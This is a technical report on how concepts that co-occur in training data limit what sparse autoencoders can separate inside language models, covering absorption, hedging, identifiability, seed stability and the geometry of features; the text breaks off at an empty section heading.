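# How co-occurring concepts in training data distort what sparse autoencoders can separate

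## How sparse autoencoders separate concepts, and what co-occurrence means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to try to break that activity into separate concepts that a person can read. The training needs no labels and relies instead on statistics, so concepts that appear separately in the text are easier to separate than concepts that appear together. Concepts often appear together in ordinary text. Every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word starting with S, and a passage about December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. How an SAE handles co-occurring concepts determines whether researchers can isolate a concept inside a model, and whether their claims to have done so are credible.

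### Concepts as directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. That list is the token's activation at a given layer, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The individual numbers seldom mean much. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed that large language models rarely seem to give a clean concept a single neuron. Their working assumption, which most of the field shares, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. If concept $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present on a token to degree $f_i$, the activation is a sum:

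$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the token "Canada" as an example. We might expect the sum for this token to contain "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", with nearly every other concept at zero.

In this report, a feature is a concept that the model itself represents, usually as one of these directions. This definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered several versions without committing to one, though they had a strong intuition that "cat" and "car" are features while "cat plus car" is only a mixture of two. That intuition is harder to apply to concepts that nearly always occur together.

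### Superposition

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A model can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

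*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest worked case. Two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so the model stores only $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is on (1) or off (0), independently, with probability $p$ of being on. The decoder estimates the first feature as $h$ when $h$ is positive and the second as $-h$ when $h$ is negative, and otherwise gives zero. These estimates are exact unless both features are on. In that case the features cancel, $h$ is zero, and the decoder gives the same output as when both are off.

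That failure happens with probability $p^2$ if the two features are independent and each is active with probability $p$. If each is active on one token in twenty, both are active on one token in four hundred, and the decoder still recovers about 95% of the variance of each. Superposition therefore loses little information when features are rarely active together. If two features are active together more often than independence predicts, the failure happens more often.

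### The autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo superposition by giving each feature a unit of its own. It has two steps:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of mostly zero entries, called latents. Each latent has an encoder direction (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to how strongly it fires. The $b$ terms are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ sets weak or negative values to zero. A latent's two directions can differ, and some of the trouble with co-occurring features lies in that difference.

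The number of latents is the dictionary size, or width. It can be very large: Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. Training adjusts all the weights to make one quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \text{auxiliary terms}$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using too many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. The auxiliary terms mostly serve to revive latents that have stopped firing. Because no term refers to concepts, the hope is that the best way to reconstruct activations from a few components is to use the same components the model used.

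*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on artificial activations built from four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, one firing on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered every feature, one per latent. In a real model, nobody has a list of the true features to compare against, so it helps to distinguish "latent" from "feature", although many papers use "feature" for both. A latent is a unit of the trained SAE, and whether it matches anything in the model is disputed. Shi and colleagues report that the team behind Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs, warned that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

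### How the versions impose sparsity

The main SAE designs differ in how they keep most latents at zero. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input.

The original method uses an L1 penalty, in which $S(z)$ is the sum of the latents' values. The penalty is meant to reduce how many latents fire, but it also reduces how strongly the right one fires. Suppose one feature is present at strength 1 and one latent with a unit-length decoder direction represents it. The loss is then $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. The L1 penalty also requires a constraint on the decoder directions, which designers usually fix at unit length. Without a constraint, training could cut the penalty by halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder direction, without making the SAE any sparser.

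TopK, the design that Gao and colleagues used, drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest, so the designer sets L0 directly. With a fixed $k$, every token gets the same number of latents, even though some need more than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) therefore applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, which keeps the average at $k$ but lets individual tokens use more or fewer.

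*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, an activation function that gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$. A latent outputs zero below its threshold and passes its value through unchanged above it, which removes the shrinkage. The penalty is L0, the number of active latents. Because this count changes in jumps, it provides no gradient for training, so the method uses an estimated gradient for values close to the threshold.

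In every version somebody ends up choosing L0, either outright or by turning $\lambda$ until it comes out right.

### Probes and scores

Measuring how well a latent tracks a concept requires labelled examples and a way of counting mistakes. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. If 100 tokens in a sample start with S, and a latent fires on 60 tokens of which 57 start with S, its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.57. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which here is 0.71. A reader who looks only at the tokens where a latent fires most strongly can judge its precision but not its recall. For detectors that output a score rather than a yes or no, researchers often use AUROC instead, which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and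 a perfect detector gives 1.0.

The standard baseline for judging a latent is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations using labels. It finds the direction that best separates tokens with the concept from tokens without it. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that can use only $k$ latents (or neurons). Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues choose these by fitting a probe with a penalty on its weights, keeping the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and fitting a new probe on those alone. Setting $k=1$ tests whether a single latent represents the concept, and raising $k$ shows whether other latents also represent part of it.

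A successful probe shows that the information can be read, but not that the model uses it. A weak linear probe also does not prove that a feature is absent. In the one-dimensional example above, no linear probe recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rarely the two collide.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested how well latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, recognise a token's first letter. For each letter, they trained a probe and chose the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. No SAE matched the probes. SAEs with low L0 tended to have first-letter latents with high precision but poor recall, while those with high L0 tended to show the reverse.

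### Four relations between two features

Any input can turn on both features A and B, only one of them, or neither. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, ran toy experiments on the four pairs below. In all four, A is on for a quarter of inputs. The cells are calculated from the firing probabilities the researchers chose. The last column divides the "both" cell by the value expected if A and B were independent.

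| Relation | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Both ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Positively correlated | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.675 | 1.6 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Parent (A) and child (B) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.75 | 4.0 |

Three of the rows have the same value in the "both" cell. A count of how often two features appear together is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing how often B appears without A. In the parent-and-child row, B never appears without A. Negative correlation is easy to overlook because it involves features not appearing together, but it is common throughout language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of "Harry Potter" and "French poetry".

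*A is for Absorption* uses the parent concept "starts with S" and the child concept "short". Every "short" token starts with S, but many tokens that start with S are not "short". The right answer can be checked by spelling, which isn't possible for concepts like deception. On the token "short", the activation contains both directions, and an SAE that had separated them would fire two latents.

### What "co-occurrence" can refer to

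The word covers three separate facts, and an argument can slide from one to another without anyone noticing.

Words co-occur when they appear in the same stretch of text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) records which of 10,000 common words appear in each stretch of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" appear together more often than they would by chance. This is a property of the text, so we can measure it without examining a model.

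Features co-occur when they are active on the same token. The table of probabilities uses "co-occurrence" in this sense, as does the rest of this report unless it specifies otherwise. The features in a real model are unknown, so researchers count how often latents fire together instead. Under BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. To remove this dependence, *MetaSAEs* (2026) counts with a fixed threshold for each latent, calibrated on 5 million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as before. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most latents fire independently of one another, while a small fraction form clusters that fire together more than chance predicts. They also found that this co-occurrence becomes rarer as SAEs get wider. These findings may not hold for features. If an SAE's "starts with S" latent has been trained not to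 fire on "short", it never fires together with the "short" latent, although the two features co-occur every time "short" appears.

Two directions overlap when they are not at right angles ($w_i \cdot w_j \neq 0$). Overlap is a property of the model's geometry, and it may or may not match the features' correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on their word lists and found that it gave correlated features overlapping directions. For example, it placed "Christmas" near "December", so that the presence of one helped to reconstruct the other. In the toy experiments of *Feature Hedging*, by contrast, correlated features are at exact right angles by construction. In Shi and colleagues' example, two features fire independently but share a single dimension, so they overlap as much as two directions can.

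### Four distortions

SAEs depart from a model's features in several known ways. These four come up most often where features do not fire independently.

| Distortion | What happens | When it gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | One general latent in a small SAE becomes several specific latents in a larger one, as when "starts with L" becomes one latent for "L" and one for "l" | Wider or sparser SAEs |
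| Feature absorption | The "short" latent takes over the "starts with S" direction, and the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short" | Wider or sparser SAEs |
| Feature hedging | An SAE has too few latents, and the latent for one feature takes in part of a correlated feature that has none | Narrower SAEs |
| Mixing from low L0 | An SAE may have enough latents but can use too few per token, and its latents blend correlated features | L0 further below the number of features really active |

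## What counts as isolating a concept, and when the data rule it out

Calling something a distortion implies a standard, and it is best to set that standard before choosing a tool. Otherwise it is easy to find a latent that looks right and adopt whichever test it happens to pass.

### Three tests

A latent that isolates a concept should pass a firing test, a steering test and a seed test.

The firing test uses labelled examples to check that the latent fires on every case of the concept and on nothing else, so precision and recall should both be close to 1. If the concept almost always appears with another, most of the evidence comes from the few examples where only one of them appears.

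Steering means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering a latent while the model runs. Raising an isolated latent should introduce its concept and have no effects beyond those the concept normally has. For example, raising a clean "December" latent may well make a model write more about Christmas if the model has learned when Christmas falls. The fair comparison is with the model's output when the concept comes from the prompt, such as one that mentions December but no holidays.

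The seed test checks whether a latent reappears when the SAE is retrained from different random starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed. A latent that reflects something in the model should reappear. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses this idea to define an SAE as identifiable if separate runs on unlimited data give nearly the same decoder directions and nearly the same latent values on every input, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Researchers can check this on a real model without a list of its true features. But separate runs can also repeat the same mistake, so stability is necessary for an SAE to have found the model's own concepts but does not prove that it has.

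### When two features always fire together

Suppose features A and B are active on exactly the same tokens, always at the same strength $f$. For any vector $d$ at all,

$$f\,w_A + f\,w_B = f\,(w_A + d) + f\,(w_B - d)$$

so an SAE with decoder directions $w_A + d$ and $w_B - d$ reconstructs every token exactly as well as one with the true directions. More data of the same kind cannot help, because every new token repeats the same sum. Labels cannot help either, because the list of tokens with A is also the list of tokens with B. A single latent along $w_A + w_B$ does the same job with one active latent instead of two, so the sparsity term actually counts against the right answer.

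If the strengths of A and B vary separately, the tokens spread over part of a plane instead of lying on a line. This provides more information, but counting active latents doesn't use it, because many pairs of directions in the plane can reconstruct every token with two latents each. Inputs that contain only one of the two concepts would help, but someone may have to write them.

SAEs descend from dictionary learning, an older field with theorems about when a sparse decomposition is unique up to the order and scale of the directions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved uniqueness when no two different sparse combinations of the true directions give the same activation and the data include enough samples from every possible set of $k$ active features. For each set, $k+1$ random samples are enough. With 256 features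 and eight active at a time, there are about 410 trillion such sets.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that far fewer sets are enough. Its condition on co-occurrence is that each feature must be the only one shared by all the sets of active features that contain it. For example, nine features could be arranged in a three-by-three grid, with each sample activating one whole row or one whole column. No feature is ever active alone, and each regularly co-occurs with four others. But each is the only feature common to its row and its column, so these six sets (three rows and three columns) satisfy the condition.

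Heavy co-occurrence alone therefore does not make a feature fail the condition. A feature fails when another feature is always present with it. Two features that always fire together both fail, and so does a child feature such as "short", because its parent, "starts with S", is present whenever it is. The parent passes because it also appears without the child. Failing the condition removes the guarantee of recovery but does not by itself make recovery impossible. The equation above shows that recovery is impossible when two features always co-occur at equal strength. For a parent and child at fixed strengths, an SAE can replace the true pair with one latent for the parent alone and one for the two together. This alternative is equally exact and sparser, which is how absorption begins.

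### When they nearly always do

A few exceptions can satisfy a condition on sets, but a small calculation shows why they usually don't change what an SAE learns.

Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ have length 1 and stand at right angles. Both are on at strength 1 in every active case except a share $\varepsilon$, where only one of them appears. Give the SAE one blended latent with decoder direction $u = (w_A + w_B)/\sqrt{2}$. When both features are on, the activation is $\sqrt{2}\,u$, and the blend reconstructs it exactly. When only A is on, the best the blend can do is to project $w_A$ onto $u$, which leaves a squared error of

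$$\lVert w_A - (w_A \cdot u)\,u \rVert^2 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The same holds for B, so blending the two adds an average loss of $0.5\,\varepsilon$ per active case. The last column of the table is for the blend used as a detector for A, on the assumption that half the exceptions are A alone and half are B alone.

| Share of exceptions ($\varepsilon$) | Squared error per active case | Share of the pair's squared length lost | Precision for A |
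|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 2.6% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.25% | 0.995 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.025% | 0.9995 |

Separate latents would remove this error, but they use two active latents in almost every case where the blend uses one. If the loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the blend has lower loss whenever $\varepsilon < 2\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.05$, this holds when the features occur separately in fewer than one in eleven active cases. Adding latents does not guarantee separation, because an SAE with three could use one for "both", one for "only A" and one for "only B", with no error and a single active latent each time.

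The precision column shows that a latent can score well on the firing test without isolating a concept. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, an even blend of features A and B detects A with a precision of 0.995 and a recall of 1.0, and few people would check further. But the blend fires wrongly on every token where B appears without A. Steering reveals the problem, because raising the latent adds A and B in equal amounts. The seed test may miss it, because any run that finds the lowest-loss solution will find the same blend.

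This also explains why the classical guarantees offer little assurance about SAEs. Garfinkle and Hillar allow for noise, but they require a small error on every sample. SAE training minimizes the average error, which can be tiny while the error on the exceptions stays large.

### Correlated factors in other autoencoders

Researchers met the same difficulty earlier in work on disentanglement, which tries to give each underlying factor in a set of images (size, colour, position) its own number in a compressed code. Most of this work uses variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers meant to be statistically independent. These models do not rely on sparsity, so the results do not transfer directly to SAEs.

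Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that separating the factors behind unlabelled data is impossible without further assumptions, even when the factors are independent. Any set of independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every original one while the overall distribution stays the same. For example, if two independent bell-curve variables have equal spread, rotating the plane by 45 degrees mixes them but leaves the cloud of points looking the same. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets and found that the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no way to identify the good models without labels.

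Unlike these models, SAEs rely on the assumption that features are sparse. If they are, a feature appears on some tokens with few or no others, and those tokens reveal its direction, but correlation between features removes them from the data.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues studied how correlation affects variational autoencoders in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020). Their running example is foot length and body height. A model with one independent number for each would also generate tall people with tiny feet. The data contain no such people, so this model would fit the data worse than an entangled model, which mixes the two factors. Träuble and colleagues proved that when the factors are correlated and the model's numbers are independent, a model can match the data perfectly only if it is entangled.

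Their experiments on 4,260 models support this where the correlation is strong. In one set of images, they tied the size of an object to the angle of view and scored how hard it was to separate the two in the trained code. The score was 0.38 with the strongest correlation, 0.26 and 0.13 with weaker ones, and 0.08 with none, while a typical uncorrelated pair scored about 0.09. The models had usually learned one number for the two factors rising together and another for the difference between them. Using a hundred labelled images to correct these two numbers after training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17 and from 0.26 to 0.10. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect separation. These results are fairly encouraging for anyone with labels, as long as the factors sometimes vary separately.

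*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even full supervision cannot put correlated factors into statistically independent parts of a code, and proposes conditional independence as the target instead. Accurate measurements of foot length and height, for example, will be correlated because foot length and height are. Latents that fire together may therefore still isolate their concepts, and statistical independence is not a sign that latents have isolated them.

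### Failures that need no correlation

Even when features are independent of one another, an SAE may not recover them all. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived an exact solution for a simplified SAE with independent features, no L1 penalty, and the same weights for encoding and decoding. They proved that it recovers all the features in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost no input contains more than one. There is no general guarantee short of that limit.

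One example has three features in two dimensions. The first feature has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. With true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second and third features partly cancel, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, so the second comes out weaker than the first despite being the strongest in the input, and the third disappears. The theorem doesn't give a figure for how much sparsity is enough.

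Extreme sparsity does not guarantee that an SAE recovers the true features either. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) treated features as so rare that they appear one at a time. They also let the encoder and decoder differ, as they do in most real SAEs, and allowed more latents than features. Even then, some solutions reach zero reconstruction error without recovering a single true feature.

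Training can also get stuck in a poor solution. In the smallest example from Tang and colleagues, two features at right angles never appear together. One latent fires on both and adds half of each to the reconstruction, while the other latent never fires. The total squared error is 1 when it could be 0, yet no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it. Tang and colleagues proved that such traps exist for many of the ways latents can share features. Restarting dead latents during training helps it escape them.

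How often this matters depends a good deal on the SAE's design. Tang and colleagues built a test with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each off at least 99% of the time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had a cosine above 0.95 with it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). TopK and BatchTopK SAEs recovered about 85% of the features, while JumpReLU SAEs and SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered none. They then pinned some latents to known features, which raised recovery of the remaining features to 88% for TopK and 89% for BatchTopK.

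### What changes with the seed

For real language models, we have to rely more on the seed test. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both gave that pairing with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia-160M, a small open research model, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each shared 42% of them. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

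The two SAEs shared fewer latents when they were wider or had a larger $k$, and more when they were trained for longer. Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation predicted its firing well, but its cosine similarity with its paired latent in the other SAE was only about 0.1. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a latent will reappear in another SAE.

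The 0.7 threshold is also lenient enough that a latent that isolates one feature in one run could count as the same latent as an even blend of two features in the next. An even blend of two features at right angles has a cosine of 0.707 with each of them.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, using the same threshold but only decoder directions. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10%, the unstable latents, reappeared in at most 5%. Training on up to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off. The unstable latents contributed less to reconstruction and to the model's predictions, and they often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

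The finding most relevant to co-occurrence is that the unstable latents changed individually from run to run, but as a group filled much the same low-dimensional region each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time, and the other 80 almost always. The equation for perfect co-occurrence has the same freedom, since the sum is fixed but the way of dividing it is not. They do not claim that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises like this. Still, a latent that fails the seed test may belong to a group that would pass it, in which case it makes more sense to study the group.

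A control experiment used a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned no concepts. Automatic explanations of its latents could still score well, but the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, so the seed test can detect a lack of learned concepts that explanation scores miss.

Latents can be stable without being correct. In the GPT-2 comparison, 81% of an L1 SAE's latents were stable, against 52% for a TopK SAE with about the same number active. Yet the L1 design was the one that recovered no features in the test by Tang and colleagues. The two tests used different data, so the comparison is loose.

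Nelson and colleagues proved that two SAEs can learn the same directions and still fire different latents on the same input. Suppose a dictionary has latents for A, for B and for the blend of the two. When both features are present, one encoder can fire the blend and another can fire A and B, with the same reconstruction. In their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, matched decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 across seeds, but on a given input, the latents active in both runs made up only 40% of those active in either. Letting latents take negative values raised this to 63%. A more powerful encoder gave almost perfect agreement on the simpler of two artificial datasets but reduced agreement on Pythia, which the researchers attribute to difficulties in training. Their theorem guaranteeing near-stability requires, among other conditions, that no two latents always fire together.

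### What training actually reaches

The theorems describe what the data allow or what the best solution looks like. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) measured where training ends up, using an experiment that a research agenda on superposition had specified in advance. The data contain 256 known features in 64 dimensions, and a chosen share of the features are nested in parent-and-child pairs. Without nesting, about eight features are active at a time. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs from separate random starts across ten combinations of nesting, sparsity penalty and width, and expected to see either recovery or merging.

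The SAEs neither recovered the features nor merged them. Recovery required a separate latent with a cosine of at least 0.95 for every feature, but even in the best of the ten settings, only 3.6% of features had one. A merge required a latent to be almost exactly a combination of two features, and none was. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase. For the typical feature, the nearest latent had a cosine between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.35 for random directions. The share of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. With no nesting, more than 120 latents fired on an input with about eight active features.

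Doubling the training length in the best-aligned setting at the narrower width raised the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs with the faster, standard method, covering every combination in the original plan, and again found no full recovery and no merge. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents helped more than changing the nesting did, but it raised the share of features matched only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

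The study shows most clearly that low reconstruction error is not evidence that an SAE has isolated a concept. It provides less evidence about co-occurrence. The SAEs failed just as completely when all the features were independent, so nesting cannot be the main cause. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity, because each nested child is 32 times rarer than an ordinary feature.

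The thresholds are also strict. A latent with a cosine of 0.94 counts as a miss, and any activation above 10⁻⁸ counts as firing, which inflates the density figures. All the SAEs used a plain L1 penalty and the same single draw of true directions. Tang and colleagues also found that L1 SAEs recovered nothing where TopK SAEs recovered most features. But their data were much less crowded than Plascencia's, with about ten active features in 768 dimensions instead of eight in 64. Until someone trains TopK SAEs on Plascencia's data, it will be hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the penalty and how much from the crowding.

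## Checking what the model itself has merged

The calculations so far put features A and B at right angles in the model, so any blending came from the SAE. A real model may instead store two correlated concepts along a single direction. In that case, an SAE with one latent for both describes the model correctly, and changing the SAE's width or sparsity will not separate them. It therefore makes sense to examine the model before adjusting the SAE.

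### When interference helps

The autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained on word lists stands in for a language model. Unlike an SAE, it squeezes its input into fewer numbers. The input is a list of features $f_j$, each 1 or 0. The encoder adds up the directions of the features that are present, and the decoder reads the sum back along the same directions. Its estimate of feature $i$ is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

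where ReLU turns negative values into zero and $b_i$ is a constant offset. The first term is the feature's own signal and the sum is interference from the others. When features are independent, the interference is noise, and the best arrangement keeps it small and uses a negative offset to remove what remains. When features are correlated, the interference carries information, because the presence of one feature is evidence for another.

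Suppose A and B nearly always appear together and share one dimension, with $w_A = w_B = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and no offset. When both are present, each estimate is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, which is exact. When A appears alone, both estimates are $\tfrac12$, for a total squared error of $\tfrac12$. The blended SAE latent calculated earlier has the same error, so pressure to compress favors merging the two features in the model for much the same reason as in the SAE.

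The weights can also be smaller when features share dimensions. Recovering $d$ features separately requires a direction of length about 1 for each, so the squared weights add up to about $d$. If the autoencoder instead projects the data onto $m$ shared dimensions, the squared weights add up to $m$. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, that sum is a tenth as large. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours sharing. The projection is exact only if the correlations confine the data to $m$ dimensions, which is roughly true of text.

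Elhage and colleagues had found the opposite in their toy models, where correlated features tended to take directions at right angles. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the earlier models' data, features were correlated only within pairs, and no small set of shared directions captured most of the variation.

### Ten thousand words of Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues took their word lists from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the known features had realistic correlations. Each of the 1.6 million training samples covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. With 200 dimensions, the learned word directions formed clear clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

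January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the two main directions of variation in the raw month data already trace a circle. The autoencoder's directions for the months, learned with 1,000 dimensions, reproduced this circle. No two months were at right angles, but a purely linear decoder still recovered 98% of their variance.

When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructed it at about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" supplied much of the rest. The other words improved the estimate in 81% of the held-out samples containing "Christmas". If all twelve months appear, their contributions nearly cancel, so a list of months does not produce a false "Christmas". The negative offset suppresses the signal from passages that only resemble Christmas ones.

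The autoencoder barely reconstructed "Beatles" alone, but recovered more than half its variance when it appeared with its usual companions. Frequency also seems to matter, since the months moved to separate directions well before the rarer Roman numerals did as the number of dimensions grew. A rare concept with common companions is therefore a likely candidate for merging. Even words that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly sat in sensible clusters, so finding a concept's direction among related ones does not show that the model represents it accurately.

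### When the correlation breaks

An arrangement learned from one set of correlations works less well on data with different ones. Prieto and colleagues note that the interference no longer aligns with the signal. A mention of Christmas comes out weak without the words that usually appear with it, and the autoencoder can miss a rarer word altogether. Testing whether a latent isolates a concept requires these same examples, so a latent can fail the test because the model's own representation is weak there.

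*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, for which the model could answer each step separately. The study measured how much the model's activations for the two steps overlapped, without running the combined question. On Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the combined questions fell as overlap rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions sorted by overlap. Results were similar on two other models. This supports the idea that overlapping directions make concepts harder to combine, but it doesn't show that co-occurrence caused the overlap. In a smaller synthetic task, Lu and colleagues ruled out co-occurrence in the training data as an explanation for the errors.

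Removing the texts in which two concepts appear together may not separate them either. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from co-occurrence counts. They proved that if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the months' vectors form a circle. They then deleted every entry that paired two months from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 Wikipedia words. The months (excluding "May") still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and their co-occurrences with the months were enough to preserve the circle.

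The proofs cover word embeddings, but larger language models show the same circles. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those among major and minor chords. The deletion experiment means that a pair's co-occurrence count can understate how strongly the rest of the vocabulary ties the two together, which matters to anyone trying to isolate one of them.

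### Other reasons for sharing a direction

A model can also reuse the same dimensions for concepts such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" because they rarely appear together. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call this incidental interference. They call interference structural when concepts such as the days of the week share a space because the relations between them matter.

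To find which features share space, they put the feature directions in the columns of a matrix $W$ and compute the frame operator:

$$F = WW^{\top} = \sum_i w_i w_i^{\top}$$

The eigenvectors of $F$ form perpendicular axes for the activation space, and the eigenvalues measure how much feature weight lies along each axis. Axes with the same eigenvalue span an eigenspace. If $P_e$ projects onto eigenspace $e$, then $\lVert P_e w_i\rVert^2 / \lVert w_i\rVert^2$ is the share of feature $i$ that lies in it. Two features can overlap only if both have a nonzero share in the same eigenspace, but this does not guarantee that they overlap.

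Their main example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" point 120 degrees apart in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The plane has eigenvalue 3/2 and the axis has eigenvalue 2, so the calculation finds the two groups without knowing the labels. It also gives the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself:

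$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

For "rock" this is $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = \tfrac23$, and for "heads" it is $1/(1+1) = \tfrac12$. The five fractions add up to three, the number of dimensions available.

Researchers cannot tell from the geometry why features share a dimension. "Heads" and "tails" have the same arrangement as the two independent features in the earlier one-dimensional example. To tell the cases apart, researchers need data on when the features occur. The calculation also needs the feature directions, which have to be estimated in a real model.

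Directions can form a meaningful pattern without any correlation in the inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction between pairs of 1,000 US cities, with each pair appearing only once. The network's city vectors contained a map, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. Neighbouring cities overlap along these directions because the network uses location to do the task.

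### How a truth direction can arise

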